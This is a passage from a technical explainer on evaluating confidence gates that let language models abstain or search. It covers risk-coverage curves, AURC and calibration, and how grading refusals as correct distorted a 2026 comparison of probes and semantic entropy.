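A *risk-coverage curve* shows how well a gate works at every possible threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. We start with the question the gate is most confident about and add the others in order. Suppose five answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

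| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers so far | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk, here 0.20, and lower is better. A perfect order, with both wrong answers last, would give 0.13, and random orders would average 0.40, the overall error rate. An AURC is therefore hard to interpret without the model's error rate.

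The curve also shows how many correct answers we lose by abstaining. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above. These losses favour searching over abstaining when a search tool is available, because a needless search usually wastes only time and money.

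### Gates before and after the answer

In July 2026, Brzezinka compared gates for four models on the 320 Polish entities from the refusal counts, 240 real and 80 invented. One gate was a probe trained to tell real entities from invented ones, which needs only one pass over the question. Another was semantic entropy over five sampled answers. The table gives their AURC. The columns for random and perfect orders follow from each model's error rate.

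| Model | Random order | Probe | Semantic entropy | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.84 | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.92 | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.60 | 0.712 | 0.381 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.797 | 0.708 | 0.60 |

Semantic entropy has a higher average than the probe across all four models, but without Gemma the probe averages 0.825 and semantic entropy 0.817. Three other detectors that read the model's internal states during the answer also beat the probe on the overall average but fall behind it without Gemma. Brzezinka had to adapt these three detectors, so the original versions might do better.

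The probe can also be used before the model answers, so a system could use it to send a question straight to a search tool, whereas semantic entropy can only reject answers the model has already written. The invented entities probably help the probe, since a quarter of the test is the task it was trained for and the models can't describe an invented person correctly.

The probe's original scores were badly calibrated as predictions of mistakes, with an ECE of 0.41 to 0.64. This is expected because the probe estimates whether an entity is real, and a model can be wrong about a real entity. After Platt scaling, the ECE on entities left out of the fitting was 0.00 to 0.06.

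That improvement doesn't show that the score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-14B was wrong about 313 of the 320 entities. If we gave every entity a 97.8% chance of a wrong answer, all the predictions would fall into one bin that matched the actual error rate, and the ECE would be zero. But this constant guess couldn't distinguish the seven entities that Qwen3 described correctly from the rest. Platt scaling can produce such a guess when a score is useless, by setting *a* close to 0. A low ECE should therefore be reported with a measure of ranking, such as AURC.

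### When refusals count as right answers

The probe did worse than a random order on Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.409 for separating wrong from right answers about real entities. The low score came from the grading. Gemma is the only one of the four models that refuses, and the language model that graded the answers often marked its refusals as correct, which made Gemma appear to be wrong more often about familiar entities. Brzezinka reports that about 88% of refusals were marked correct, but a breakdown in the same paper gives 327 of 543, or 60%.

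Counting refusals as correct can reverse a result. Suppose a model describes five familiar people, gets only the most familiar one right, and refuses to describe five unfamiliar people. If refusals count as correct, six replies are correct and four are wrong. A familiarity score ranks the five refusals below all four wrong answers, so it ranks the correct reply higher in only 4 of the 24 pairs of correct and wrong replies, for an AUROC of 0.17. Without the refusals, the same score ranks the one right answer above all four wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1.

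The same marking probably helped semantic entropy. Repeated refusals all mean the same thing, so their entropy is low, and the gate treats them as reliable answers. When Brzezinka removed the refusals, about 90% of Gemma's remaining answers were wrong, and no gate clearly separated the right answers from the wrong ones (every AURC was between 0.83 and 0.93). Too few answers were right to tell whether the probe works on Gemma.

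A test of a gate should therefore report separately how often the model answers and how accurate its answers are. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while another answers 50 of them and gets 35 right. The second model has lower accuracy overall (35%) but higher accuracy when it answers (70%). If its 50 refusals counted as correct, it would appear to be 85% accurate.

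An evaluation should also count searches separately. Yona and colleagues point out that an agent can answer correctly because its search tool is good, even if it can't tell which facts it already knows. They suggest penalising agents for looking up facts they already know and for trusting documents that contradict those facts, whether or not the final answer is right.
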